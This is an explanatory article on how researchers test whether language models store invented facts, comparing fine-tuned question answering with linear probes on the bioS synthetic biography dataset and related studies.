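# Linear probes and fine-tuned question answering as tests of facts planted in a language model

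## Planted facts and the two ways of testing for them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A model trained to do this well also comes to store facts. For example, after training on many pages about Abraham Lincoln, it will usually complete a sentence about his birthplace correctly. The facts are stored in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, but nobody can look them up there directly. Researchers therefore need an indirect procedure, called a readout, to test whether a trained model holds a given fact.

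Researchers commonly use two methods to test whether a language model has learned a fact. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes numbers from inside the model and predicts the fact from them. In fine-tuned question answering, researchers train the model a little further on questions with their answers, then ask it about facts that this extra training left out. The two methods sometimes disagree, and with an ordinary model it is hard to say which is right, because nobody can establish what the model had the chance to learn. The cleanest comparisons therefore use planted facts, which researchers invent and put into the training text themselves so that they know the model was exposed to them.

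### Why researchers invent the facts

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a question about where Lincoln was born. If a model trained on internet text names the right city, it may have stored the fact from a biography and applied it to the question, or it may have memorized the question and its answer together from the training data. The output is the same in both cases. Deleting such questions from the data and retraining would not show which had happened, because the data could still contain a question about the city where Lincoln grew up, or a version in French or broken English.

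Searching the training data is only of limited help. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) point out in *LMEnt* that pretraining corpora rarely come with records of where a given fact appears, and that tools which search for exact strings miss rephrasings. A search for "Buffalo Bills" will often miss a document that calls the football team "the Bills" or just "the team". They instead annotated all of English Wikipedia with the people, places and organizations that each passage mentions, and trained twelve models on it. This is a viable alternative to planting facts, and it uses facts that occur naturally in the text.

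Natural facts are correlated with one another. Someone with a Polish name is more likely than average to have been born in Poland, and a model can exploit that regularity without having stored anything about the person. The effect of frequency is also hard to isolate from that of content. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) note in *Hubble* that when a large model reproduces a sentence, it is difficult to tell whether repetition in the training data or the simplicity of the sentence explains it. Researchers who invent the facts can choose how often each one appears and what, if anything, it correlates with.

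### The bioS dataset

The standard collection of planted facts is bioS, which Allen-Zhu and Li built from the profiles of 100,000 invented people. They assembled each full name from pools of 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 last names, and redrew any duplicates. Each person has six attributes. A program picked the values of five of them uniformly at random, independently of the name and the other attributes.

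| Attribute | Possible values | Best blind guess at the whole value | Best blind guess at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 (200 years × 12 months × 28 days) | about 0.0015% | 8.3% (the month) |
| Birth city | 200 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| University | 300 | about 0.33% | 37.0% |
| Major | 100 | 1% | 4.0% |
| Employer | 263 | about 0.38% | 1.5% |
| Company city | fixed by the employer | 13.7% (always New York) | 14.8% |

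The last two columns give the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. For the first five attributes, the whole-value baseline is one divided by the number of possible values, apart from small chance differences in how often each value came up. The first-token baseline matters because several of the published results score only the first token of an answer, and it can be high. It is 37% for universities, presumably because so many of their names begin with the word "University". A first-token accuracy of 40% would therefore be barely above the baseline for universities but far above it for employers.

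A program then turned each profile into six sentences, one per attribute, choosing each sentence from about fifty templates. One entry opens "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." The rest of it covers her early years in Princeton, New Jersey, her communications studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her job at Meta Platforms in Menlo Park, California. The profiles did not need to be plausible and nobody checked that they were, so one invented employee of United Airlines has a birthday in 2088. In the basic version of the dataset, each person has a single biography, the sentences always come in the same order, and the full name appears only at the start. Other versions are augmented, which means they state the same facts several times with different wording, a different sentence order, or the full name in place of the pronouns.

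The main model in these experiments is a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Allen-Zhu and Li trained it from scratch on the biographies alone, so it could not have learned anything about Anya Forger from other text. It went through the basic dataset about 540 times. By the end, given the preceding text of the biography, it predicted the tokens that state people's attributes with well over 99% accuracy. Completing a planted sentence from the words that led up to the fact in training is called cued recall.

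*FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset of invented documents written in the styles of ordinary web pages, was created partly because the synthetic biographies, though clean, were considered quite formulaic. Allen-Zhu and Li had already partly addressed this with a second dataset, bioR, for which the language model Llama wrote looser biographies of the same people. Even so, a model trained only on short biographies is very different from a commercial one, and percentages measured on one should not be assumed to hold for the other. Later work has narrowed the gap a little. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, followed the bioS construction but also scattered the biographies of 20,000 invented people through a billion tokens of web text, where they made up about 7% of the total. They varied the number of biographies per person from 1 to 256 to measure how many exposures a model needs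 before it can recall a fact. Researchers cannot control the number of exposures for naturally occurring facts.

### The two readouts and the split between people

Both readouts start from a pretrained model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. In the bioS experiments, that text is the biographies. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage of training on a narrower set of examples, usually to make the model perform a particular task. It changes some or all of the pretrained weights.

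Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. In the 124-million-parameter model, a hidden state has 768 entries. Each layer works on the hidden states from the layer before, and the model predicts the next token from those of the last layer. If the model uses a fact about a person, some trace of that fact must appear in the hidden states.

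To build a linear probe, researchers freeze the model, run text through it and collect the hidden states at a chosen place. They then train a classifier that gives each possible answer a score, computed as a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant, and picks the answer with the highest score. For the birth city there would be 200 such scores. A classifier this simple can do little computation of its own, so when it succeeds, the information must already have been present in the hidden state in a fairly accessible form. (Allen-Zhu and Li call their probes "nearly linear", because they also allowed a small adjustment to the layer that takes in the tokens.)

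Fine-tuned question answering tests for facts through the model's ordinary output. Researchers train the model on pairs such as "What major did Anya Briar Forger study?" and "Communications", with one question for each of the six attributes. They then ask the same kinds of questions about other people and count the answers that match exactly. Unlike probing, this method changes the model being tested. Its advantage is that it measures whether the model can produce a fact when asked, which a user might care about.

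For both tests, the researchers divide the 100,000 people into halves. They train the probe or the question-answering model on one half, with the right answers supplied, and score it only on the other half, the held-out people. The pretraining text included the biographies of all 100,000 people, so the held-out people are missing only from this later training. A fact is extractable if the fine-tuned model can answer questions about it correctly for held-out people, and linearly readable if a linear probe can predict it for them.

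### What success proves

Everything else depends on one property of the dataset: a person's name carries no information about the person's attributes. Write *n* for the name of a held-out person, *a* for one of that person's attributes, and *D* for all the examples on which the readout was trained. Because the program drew each person's attributes without looking at the name or at anyone else's profile,

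P(*a* | *n*, *D*) = P(*a*).

Knowing a held-out person's name, *n*, and the answers for 50,000 other people, *D*, doesn't change the odds of any answer for that person. A readout that had only *n* and *D* would therefore have an expected accuracy no higher than the majority baseline, which comes from giving the most common value every time. A probe might memorize every answer in its training half and still do no better than this on the other half. If a readout does beat the baseline on held-out people, the extra information can only have come from the pretrained weights, so the fact was stored in pretraining.

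Luck is unlikely to matter much at this scale. Someone guessing the birth cities of 50,000 held-out people, with a 1 in 200 chance of being right about each, would score between about 0.44% and 0.56% in 95% of attempts, so even 2% accuracy would be far above what chance would produce. A correct answer about one person may still be a lucky guess, and how likely that is depends on the attribute.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, make the same argument in terms of loss, the penalty for giving low probability to the token that comes next. A model that has learned how common each value is, but nothing about individuals, cannot reduce its average loss on the attribute values below the entropy of their distribution. For 200 equally likely cities, that entropy is the base-2 logarithm of 200, or about 7.6 bits. They call this level the "no knowledge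 baseline". Their models' loss fell to the baseline early in training and stayed there for a long time before the models began to learn facts about particular people, which is some evidence that the baseline describes how a real network behaves when it has learned the statistics but not yet the individuals.

Other planted biographies do not have this property. Wei and colleagues worked in a much more realistic setting, inserting invented biographies into the training data of models with up to 8 billion parameters. But to make the profiles plausible, they chose each name to suit the person's nationality. A probe that predicts nationality from such a name may only have found the ordinary association between names and countries. Their design has a different safeguard, which is to randomly assign each biography to appear in training between 0 and 256 times. Results on the biographies that never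 appeared show how well a model can do by guessing.

The company city is the one exception to independence in bioS. It is the city of the employer's headquarters, so everyone at Meta works in Menlo Park. The city is still independent of the name, so accuracy above the baseline shows that the model stored something about the person, though not necessarily the city. A readout could recover the employer from the model, learn from the training half which city goes with which employer, and give the right city even if the model had never linked that city to that person. The dependence can also lower a readout's accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that when the biography names the company first, the model attaches the city to the company instead of to the person, and their question answering does worst on company city.

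### What failure leaves open

A readout can score at the baseline even when the model has stored the facts. In the bioS experiments, cued recall is nearly perfect, so the facts must be in the weights in some form, yet question answering fails for most held-out facts when the model has had only one biography per person. Any of several causes would produce this low score. The model may have stored the employer as the continuation of a particular run of sentences, with no direct tie to the name. The information may be in the hidden states but arranged so that no weighted sum can pick it out, or the fine-tuning may have damaged it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, add that a model may have learned a fact and still be unable to produce it through a given request form, the particular wording someone uses to ask for it.

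The choice of readout matters because people use readouts to decide what fine-tuning did. Suppose a model answers 20% of a set of questions correctly before fine-tuning and 90% afterwards. With planted facts and held-out people, the gain must come from better access to what pretraining stored, because the fine-tuning examples did not contain the answers. With real facts the division is seldom so clean, and one has to test whether the original model already held the answers. If a probe finds them there, the gain looks like better access to old knowledge, but a tester whose readout missed them would attribute the same gain to new learning. Researchers also disagree about what should count as already knowing a fact. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why this matters for safety. Someone with little data and computing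 power may be able to bring out a latent capability, whereas teaching a model something new takes more information and the resources needed are easier to predict. Accuracy before and after fine-tuning does not distinguish the two cases, since a model with a latent capability and a model without it can start from the same score.

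## Fine-tuned question answering as a test

Allen-Zhu and Li tested models that had trained on the basic bioS dataset. The models could complete almost every planted sentence, yet after fine-tuning they gave wrong answers to about nine in ten questions about held-out people. This result still drives much of the argument about planted facts, but how much it proves depends on what the researchers tried.

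### The questions and the fine-tuning

The six questions are plainly worded. For example, the company city question is "Where did Anya Briar Forger work?", and the correct answer is "Menlo Park, CA". Only exact matches count, so answering "Meta" instead of "Meta Platforms" scores zero, and a birth date must have the right month, day and year. Always giving the most common answer would score about 2.7% on average across the six questions, with nearly all of that coming from the company city question.

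The training half supplies 300,000 question-and-answer pairs (50,000 people with six questions each), and there are two ways to train on them. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to some of them. If *W* is a table of weights with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA replaces it with

*W*′ = *W* + α*AB*,

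where *A* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *B* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and α is a constant that rescales the correction. Only *A* and *B* change during training. *A* starts out as all zeros, so the model begins exactly as pretraining left it. The number *r*, called the rank, limits how much the correction can do. A 768-by-768 table in the smallest bioS model holds 589,824 weights, while a rank-8 correction to it has 12,288 adjustable numbers, or about 2% as many.

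Allen-Zhu and Li applied LoRA to the query and value matrices, trying ranks from 2 to 32, and to the embedding layer, trying ranks from 0 to 128. In the part of each layer that passes information between tokens, the query matrices help determine which earlier tokens a given token draws on, and the value matrices determine what it takes from them. The embedding layer is the table that turns each token into the first list of numbers the model works with.

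A high rank helped on the embedding layer but made little difference on the query and value matrices. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to the change in the kind of text the model receives. The models had trained from scratch on biographies, which consist entirely of statements, so they had presumably seen few or no question marks or words like "What". Fine-tuning has to make such tokens usable before the model can answer anything, and the embedding layer is the natural place to do that. A rank-128 update to this layer is large, with about 6.5 million trainable parameters. LoRA also did better than full fine-tuning on held-out people. In a companion paper on how models manipulate stored facts, Allen-Zhu and Li explain that LoRA prevents overfitting, in which a model memorizes the training answers and does worse on everything else.

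### Near-perfect recall, 9.7% of answers

The 124-million-parameter model's cued recall was over 99% accurate, but after fine-tuning the model correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about held-out people. It could answer questions in this format, since under full fine-tuning it answered nearly all those about the training half, but this ability did not carry over to the other 50,000 people.

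Even the 9.7% average overstates how well the model did on most attributes, because birth date alone supplies more than half of it. The model gave the right birth date for 33% of held-out people. Allen-Zhu and Li's companion paper breaks the scores down by attribute, including 2.3% for university, 4.0% for major, 1.1% for employer and 13.8% for company city. Always answering New York would get about the same score for company city. The scores for university, major and employer are above their baselines, and with 50,000 people the difference is too large to be luck, but for practical purposes the model could not answer those questions.

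Allen-Zhu and Li explain the exception by the order of the sentences. In the basic dataset, the birth date always comes right after the name. When the model has to predict the date, only the name has identified the person so far, so the model has to connect the date to the name.

The biography gives the person's birth date, birth city, university and major before the employer. There are about 13 million combinations of birth date and birth city, and only 100,000 people, so those two attributes nearly always identify one person. A model can therefore learn that whoever was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton works at Meta Platforms, without connecting Meta Platforms to the name Anya Briar Forger. It will then complete her biography perfectly, but a question that contains only her name lacks the details it needs to recall her employer.

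This account explains why the model answers questions about birth dates more accurately than the rest, but not why its accuracy is only 33%. The model had memorized practically all the birth dates in a position where only the name could have identified the person, yet it still got two thirds of the questions wrong. Connecting a date to the name evidently isn't enough. Perhaps the model had tied many of the dates to the name together with the particular words that followed it, such as "was born on", which the question does not repeat.

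Larger models and longer training made no real difference. A model with 682 million parameters, nearly 7,000 for every person in the dataset, failed in the same way after 1,350 training passes. So did a 302-million-parameter model trained for 1,000 passes on bioR, the looser biographies written by Llama. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results from later work with a billion parameters and 20 million people. The failures are therefore unlikely to be due to a lack of capacity in the network.

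### What augmentation changes

The score changes a lot when the pretraining text states each person's facts in more than one way. Each score in the table is an average over the six questions for held-out people.

| Biographies per person | Wording | Sentence order | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | Fixed | 9.7% |
| One | – | Shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five | Same sentences each time | Shuffled | 70% |
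| Five | New wording each time | Fixed | 41% |
| Five | New wording each time | Shuffled | 96.6% |

Every run used the same model and length of pretraining. With five biographies per person instead of one, each biography appeared about a fifth as often in training, so the facts appeared no more often, but in more varied contexts.

A model trained on one shuffled biography per person does worse than a model trained on one biography per person in the standard order. Shuffling removes the birth date's advantage, because the birth date now comes right after the name for only about one person in six, and the model still has just one sequence of text to memorize for each person. With five shuffled versions, the same employer appears after several different sets of facts. Only the name always comes before it, so the name becomes a more reliable way to predict the employer. The five versions contain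 the same sentences in different orders, so a model can score 70% without ever having seen a fact reworded.

Repeating the full name in place of the pronouns also helps, even with one biography in a fixed order. According to the companion paper's breakdown, it raises the employer score from 1.1% to 50.5%, but company city stays at 14.1%. With five reworded biographies and the full name in every sentence, employer reaches 91.9% and company city 26.8% when the employer always comes first. Putting the sentences in random order raises company city to 99.0%, which would be expected if the fixed order had led the model to associate the city with the company.

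More natural prose did not make up for a lack of repetition. With one bioR biography per person, the question-answering score was only 10.0%. Adding French translations of the bioS biographies brought the score to about 40%. Even adding other, well-documented people to the pretraining text raised the score for people with one biography each.

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, examined the effect of varied contexts in a much more abstract setting, where they could isolate it. Their facts were 100 pairs of arbitrary tokens, and the model had to produce the second token after seeing the first. They embedded the pairs in 50-token sequences generated from ten templates, each of which fixed the statistical pattern of the filler tokens and the two positions where the pair went. They varied how many templates each fact appeared in, from one to nine, while keeping the frequency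 of every fact and every template roughly constant. They then tested the model both on combinations of fact and template from its training and on combinations it had never seen.

All the models eventually recalled the facts perfectly in familiar templates, though those with more varied training took longer. A model that had seen each fact in only one template learned to recall it in unfamiliar templates after a slight delay, provided the pair always sat in the same two positions. If the positions varied, the model mostly failed, and further training did not help. The bioS questions are arguably closer to this harder case, since they put the answer where the model never saw it during pretraining.

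The best amount of variety also depended on the length of training. After about 3,000 steps, models trained with intermediate variety did best in unfamiliar templates, but by 16,000 steps the models with the most variety had caught up. A low score after a short training run might mean only that the model needed longer. The networks were tiny, with four layers and hidden states of 32 numbers, and Behnia and colleagues tested them without fine-tuning them on questions. Their results support the explanation of the bioS scores but don't show how large the effect would be in a realistic model.

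### Mixing the questions into pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li also make the facts extractable without augmentation, using what they call mixed training. They train a model from scratch, with no separate fine-tuning stage, on the biographies of all 100,000 people together with the questions and answers about half of them, and then ask it about the other half. The model answers 86.6% of the held-out questions correctly with the unaugmented biographies, and 77.7% with a single bioR biography per person. The held-out people's answers never appear as answers in training, so the model must be getting them from the biographies.

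Allen-Zhu and Li tracked the model's accuracy on each half of the people during training. The model first learned to answer questions about the training half, and then its predictions in those people's biographies improved. After a considerable delay, its predictions caught up in the biographies of the held-out people, and it finally learned to answer questions about them. The biographies of both halves were equally common in the training text, so the delay suggests that the model was learning facts from the questions first and then matching them to the biographies.

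They compare this to "studying to pass the test", where a student starts from past exam questions and looks up the answers in the textbook. In their main experiments, questions and answers made up 80% of the training tokens, and a larger share of questions improved results on held-out people, especially when the biographies were not augmented. Ordinary pretraining uses a much smaller share. The original Llama, for example, took only 2% of its training tokens from the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

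Mixed training rules out two explanations for the 9.7%: that the unaugmented biographies lack the information needed to answer the questions, and that a network of this size can't store it in an extractable form. But mixed training can't test whether facts are extractable from an existing model, because it trains a different one. Its success therefore doesn't show that the facts were extractable from the model trained on biographies alone.

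Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, repeated the comparison with three models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters that had already had ordinary pretraining. They invented 10,000 people and wrote one fixed-order biography for each. Some copies of each model trained on the biographies first and the questions afterwards, and other copies trained on both together. Both versions learned the biographies and the training answers, but the copies with mixed training scored more than 38 percentage points higher on questions about held-out people. Prior exposure to English questions evidently does not remove the problem.

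They also looked for the cause inside the models. In a mixed-trained model, a question about a person produces a hidden state similar to the one the model forms when it reaches the same fact in the biography. In a model trained in two stages, the two states are usually dissimilar. For one attribute in a Llama model, similarity exceeded the threshold separating successful from failed recall in 76% of held-out cases under mixed training, compared with 20% under two-stage training. Zhang and colleagues also found that the mixed-trained model relied mainly on the name and the words that indicate the attribute, both of which a question supplies, while the two-stage model relied on the whole preceding text. This is roughly what one would expect from the sentence-order explanation.

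### What a failed fine-tune proves

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude from their negative result that, without augmentation, extraction is "nearly impossible no matter how one finetunes it". A finite number of failures can't establish that, but their search was much more thorough than most. Besides the LoRA ranks, they tried full fine-tuning with three learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment to the weights) and two strengths of weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero). Each run lasted 50,000 steps, and for full fine-tuning they report the best score from any combination. The failure appeared in both the GPT-2 and Llama architectures.

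Fine-tuning might also have destroyed the facts, since heavy fine-tuning can make a model forget its pretraining. But LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and adds only a limited correction, improved the score only slightly. This is some evidence against forgetting.

All these runs still train the model by gradient descent on the same kind of question, followed immediately by its answer. The model can reduce its loss on such examples by learning to retrieve facts from its weights, but it can also do so by memorizing the 300,000 training answers, which doesn't help it answer questions about other people. The near-perfect scores on the training half show that full fine-tuning fit the examples, and the held-out scores suggest that it did so mostly through memorization. A different kind of training example might have led to less memorization.

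An alternative is to let the model write something before it answers. In their companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li gave every major an arbitrary rank and fine-tuned a model to judge whether one person's major ranked above another's. This model had trained on augmented biographies and could already name people's majors. It was right 53.9% of the time when it had to answer at once, against a baseline of 50.5%, and 99.6% of the time when it first wrote out the two majors. Similarly, one could fine-tune the unaugmented model to recite a person's biography from the beginning and then copy out the relevant part. This might well work for many held-out people, because cued recall in these models is nearly perfect. The method is indirect, but the answers would still come from the pretrained weights.

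Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, also give direct evidence that facts memorized in one fixed form can sometimes be extracted. They had pretrained models memorize invented facts as a name, a meaningless token and an answer, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". The facts covered five relations, with 100 facts and a separate token for each. They then fine-tuned the models on 50 of the facts, using a meaningful wording such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" After one pass through these examples, a model with 1.5 billion parameters correctly answered 76% of questions about facts left out of the fine-tuning. This brief fine-tuning substantially improved results across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

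More memorization made the later fine-tuning work better. For facts about authors, accuracy on the wording used in fine-tuning rose from 38% with three passes of memorization to 100% with twenty. If the model had memorized all the facts thoroughly, fine-tuning on even a single fact reached 75% accuracy on new wordings.

This contradicts the general claim that word-for-word memorization prevents extraction, but it does not overturn the bioS result. In Wu and colleagues' facts, the answer comes directly after the name and a token for the relation. Fine-tuning only has to teach the model that a question about someone's mother means the same as that token. When they removed the token and had the model memorize bare pairs of names, fine-tuning no longer generalized. In a bioS biography, several other facts stand between the name and the employer. Birth date, the closest equivalent to their arrangement,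 is the only attribute that fine-tuning could partly recover. Ordinary pretraining may also have helped their models, although the failure of two-stage training in Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that it isn't sufficient when the facts come in fixed-order biographies.

*Facts in Stats* suggests why fine-tuning might fail even though the network has ample capacity. For every level of variety in the training text, some weights fit the training data perfectly and also work in unfamiliar templates, but training on text with little variety does not find them. Behnia and colleagues then took a model trained with one template per fact, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer with nine templates per fact. Recall in unfamiliar templates hardly improved, so the problem lay partly in the earlier layers, which the retraining left unchanged. This makes it plausible that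 some stored facts cannot be recovered by any modest fine-tune, but it doesn't show this for retraining the whole network on varied text.

The bioS failure is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning on direct questions will not extract facts from this kind of pretraining, but weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general. A tester working with an ordinary model will usually have tried far fewer settings than Allen-Zhu and Li did, and will have no record of how the pretraining text presented the fact, so the tester's failed fine-tune is weaker evidence than theirs.

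## Linear probes as a test

A linear probe avoids some of the difficulties with fine-tuned question answering because it needs no questions, doesn't require the model to produce an answer, and leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. But the result depends heavily on which hidden state the researchers read. A probe also learns from examples labeled with the right answers, so its success might come more from those examples than from the model.

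### How a probe turns a hidden state into an answer

Write *h* for a hidden state with *d* entries, and suppose an attribute has *M* possible values. A linear probe computes

*p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*),

where *W* is a table of weights with *M* rows and *d* columns, and *b* is a list of *M* constants. *Wh* + *b* gives each value a score, *s*₁ to *s*ₘ. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one: the probability of value *i* is exp(*s*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) over all the values. For birth cities in the 124-million-parameter model, *W* has 200 rows and 768 columns.

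Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used this formula on image-recognition networks and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained the probes separately from the network so that measuring it did not change it. For fixed hidden states the training problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. Bad luck in training is therefore an unlikely explanation when a probe fails, but it is always a possible one when fine-tuning fails.

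A probe measures how accessible information is, not how much there is. No layer can add information about the right answer to what the input contains, so later layers have at most as much of it as earlier ones. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they measured. The later layers had rearranged the information so that a weighted sum could pick it out.

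One reason to expect weighted sums to work on language models is that the model's own output layer computes each token's score as a weighted sum of the entries in the last hidden state. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that anything a model conveys through a linear step like this must lie along directions that stay the same across contexts. To test this, they trained a small model on division in modular arithmetic and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The nonlinear layer gave the right answer about 95% of the time, but a linear probe on the same hidden states did so only about 20% of the time. The linear probe did succeed, however, in runs where the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circular pattern.

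An ordinary language model has to make the next token linearly readable in its last layer. It doesn't have to do this for a fact that isn't about to appear in the text, so a linear probe for that fact may fail even if the hidden state contains it.

### The two bioS probes

Allen-Zhu and Li build two probes for their invented biographies. For the in-text probe, they run a biography through the frozen model and take the last layer's hidden states at six positions, each just before one of the six attributes. In "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", for example, position 0 is the word "on". In the standard sentence order, position 4 comes just before "Meta Platforms" and position 5 just before "Menlo Park".

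At each position, the probe has to predict every attribute that the biography has not yet stated. Shortly before the birth date, for instance, it must already predict the employer. Each classifier covers all six positions. The birth date classifier predicts only the month, because the 67,200 possible dates outnumber the 50,000 people in the training half. For each of the other attributes, Allen-Zhu and Li train one classifier on the first token and another on the whole value.

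Training also adds a small LoRA-style correction to the embedding layer. The correction has rank 2, so it has two adjustable numbers for each of the 50,256 tokens in the vocabulary and two for each of the 768 entries in a hidden state.

The name-only probe's input is a starting token, the person's full name and an ending token, with no biography. The classifier reads the hidden state at the ending token in the last of the model's twelve layers. Pretraining contained no text like this, so Allen-Zhu and Li allow a larger, rank-16 correction to the embedding layer. They introduced this second probe because an in-text probe's score depends on the exact wording of the biography. A fact might be tied to a phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance", and then the in-text probe would find it but the name-only probe would not.

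The number of trainable parameters depends on the attribute. The counts below are for the whole name of the employer, with 263 possible companies.

| Trainable part | In-text probe | Name-only probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correction to the embedding layer | 102,048 | 816,384 |
| Rescaling of the hidden state before the classifier | 1,536 | 1,536 |
| Classifier weights, *W* | 201,984 | 201,984 |
| Total, without the constants *b* | 305,568 | 1,019,904 |

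The totals are about 0.25% and 0.8% of the model's size. Most of the name-only probe's parameters are in the embedding correction. This correction makes the probes only "nearly linear", because it changes the network's input, and the change then passes through twelve nonlinear layers. The hidden states are therefore not quite those the pretrained model would have computed, and the training problem is no longer convex. The correction might even lead the network to retrieve something it otherwise would not, which would be a mild form of what fine-tuning does.

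The low-rank correction can't supply the answers for held-out people, because it learns only from the training half. Its rank doesn't seem to matter much, since Allen-Zhu and Li got similar results with rank 4 for the in-text probe and rank 64 for the name-only probe. For the in-text probe, they also tried adding a low-rank correction to the query and value matrices, but this did not significantly raise the low scores on the basic dataset.

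### Where in a biography the facts become readable

The published in-text scores are for the first token of each attribute. When the model was trained on one biography per person, with the attributes in a fixed order, the probe predicts the employer with 1.2% accuracy just before the birth city, 1.3% just before the university and 2.4% just before the major. The baseline is 1.5%. Just before the employer's name, the accuracy is 99.5%.

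With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe predicts the employer with 99.9% accuracy from the first position, before the biography has stated any attribute. Accuracy at that position is at least 99.8% for all six attributes. Predictions of whole values follow much the same pattern, except that accuracy falls short of 100% for long values such as university names.

The intermediate cases show more about what the model relies on. With two reworded biographies per person, both in the standard order, accuracy on the employer rises from 3.0% at the first position to 3.8% after the birth date, 8.4% after the birth city and 34.6% after the university. The name was there from the start, so the improvement must come from the other facts. When a single biography repeats the full name in every sentence, accuracy on the employer is already 53.1% just before the birth city and only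 55.5% two attributes later, so the model gets most of what it can from the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li examined this dependence more closely with a variant of the dataset that kept the sentences in pairs. The birth date always came before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the company city, but the order of the pairs varied. They sorted the probe's predictions by which attributes the text had already stated. Accuracy on the second member of a pair depended heavily on whether the first had appeared, even for people with two biographies. Giving each person five biographies reduced the dependence but did not remove it.

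A probe's success can easily mislead, as the company city shows. With one fixed-order biography, the probe's accuracy on the city is 13.0% just before the major, slightly below the baseline, and 69.1% just before the employer's name. The text before the employer's name states neither the employer nor the city. But the model is about to output the employer, so the employer must be readable in the hidden state. The probe can predict the city from the employer, so the 69.1% doesn't show that the hidden state contains the city.

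Allen-Zhu and Li also noticed that the probe's accuracy on the birth date could improve after phrases such as "was born on" or "has birthday in". They suggest that the model associates the date partly with the sentence's structure. This may help explain why fine-tuning recovered only a third of the birth dates.

### Why 19% can mean almost nothing

Shuffled biographies make the in-text scores harder to interpret, because the attribute that the probe has to predict may come next in the text. When each person has one shuffled biography, accuracy on the birth city is 19.2% at the first position. That is nearly eight times the 2.5% baseline, but it may overstate how much knowledge is tied to the name.

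A calculation that Allen-Zhu and Li do not make, but which needs only their published scores, suggests otherwise. Suppose the model can supply the city only in its own place, when the sentence has already reached something like "She spent her early years in". If the text has stated *i* attributes and the city is not among them, the city is equally likely to be in any of the 6 − *i* remaining places. It therefore comes next with probability 1/(6 − *i*), and the probe is then right every time. Otherwise it can only guess, with 2.5% accuracy. The expected score is

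1/(6 − *i*) + (1 − 1/(6 − *i*)) × 2.5%.

The last column below reverses the calculation to show how accurate the probe must have been on the people whose city did not come next.

| Attributes already stated | Published accuracy | Expected accuracy | Implied accuracy when the city is not next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.2% | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 22.9% | 22.0% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 28.5% | 26.9% | 4.7% |
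| 3 | 36.8% | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 53.3% | 51.3% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | – |

The formula accounts for nearly all of the published accuracy. The remaining accuracy is 3.0% at the first position, against a baseline of 2.5%, and it grows slightly as other facts appear in the text. The model has stored almost no information about the birth city that can be retrieved from the name alone.

Much of the probe's accuracy remains after the same correction where there is real knowledge. For people with five shuffled copies of the same six sentences, accuracy on the birth city at the first position is 58.0%, which implies that the probe was right for about half of those whose city did not come next. Even with only one shuffled biography, accuracy on the employer after four attributes is 72.6%, compared with 50.8% from the formula, presumably because the text has often stated the company city by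 then, which narrows down the employer.

The name-only probe avoids this problem because its input contains no half-finished sentence to indicate which attribute comes next. This makes it the better measure of what the model connects to the name. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the probe's accuracy closely follows that of fine-tuned question answering.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the hidden states

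The jump from 2.4% to 99.5% happens between two positions in the same biography. The model's weights contain the employer and are the same at both positions, but only the later position has enough preceding text for the model to compute the employer. A probe can only find what the forward pass (the model's run of calculations from input to output) has computed on that particular input, so a fact can be in the weights without appearing in any of the hidden states that the probe reads.

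*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that low probe accuracy may mean either that the hidden states do not capture the information or that the information is not linearly accessible. Either could explain the low employer scores for the fixed-order bioS biographies. The published probes also read only the last layer, so they would miss a fact that appeared in a middle layer and faded before the last.

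A probe's result can depend heavily on which layer it reads. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,000 invented entities with 20 attributes each, along with problems such as finding which of three entities has the highest value. The training data contained all the basic facts, but some entities never appeared in the training problems. The researchers then probed for the answers to new problems about those entities. In a model that had learned to answer directly, they could not read the answer from the early layers. It became gradually easier to read through the middle layers and was easiest near the output. The basic facts were already stored in the weights, but the model computed the comparison only as it ran through its layers.

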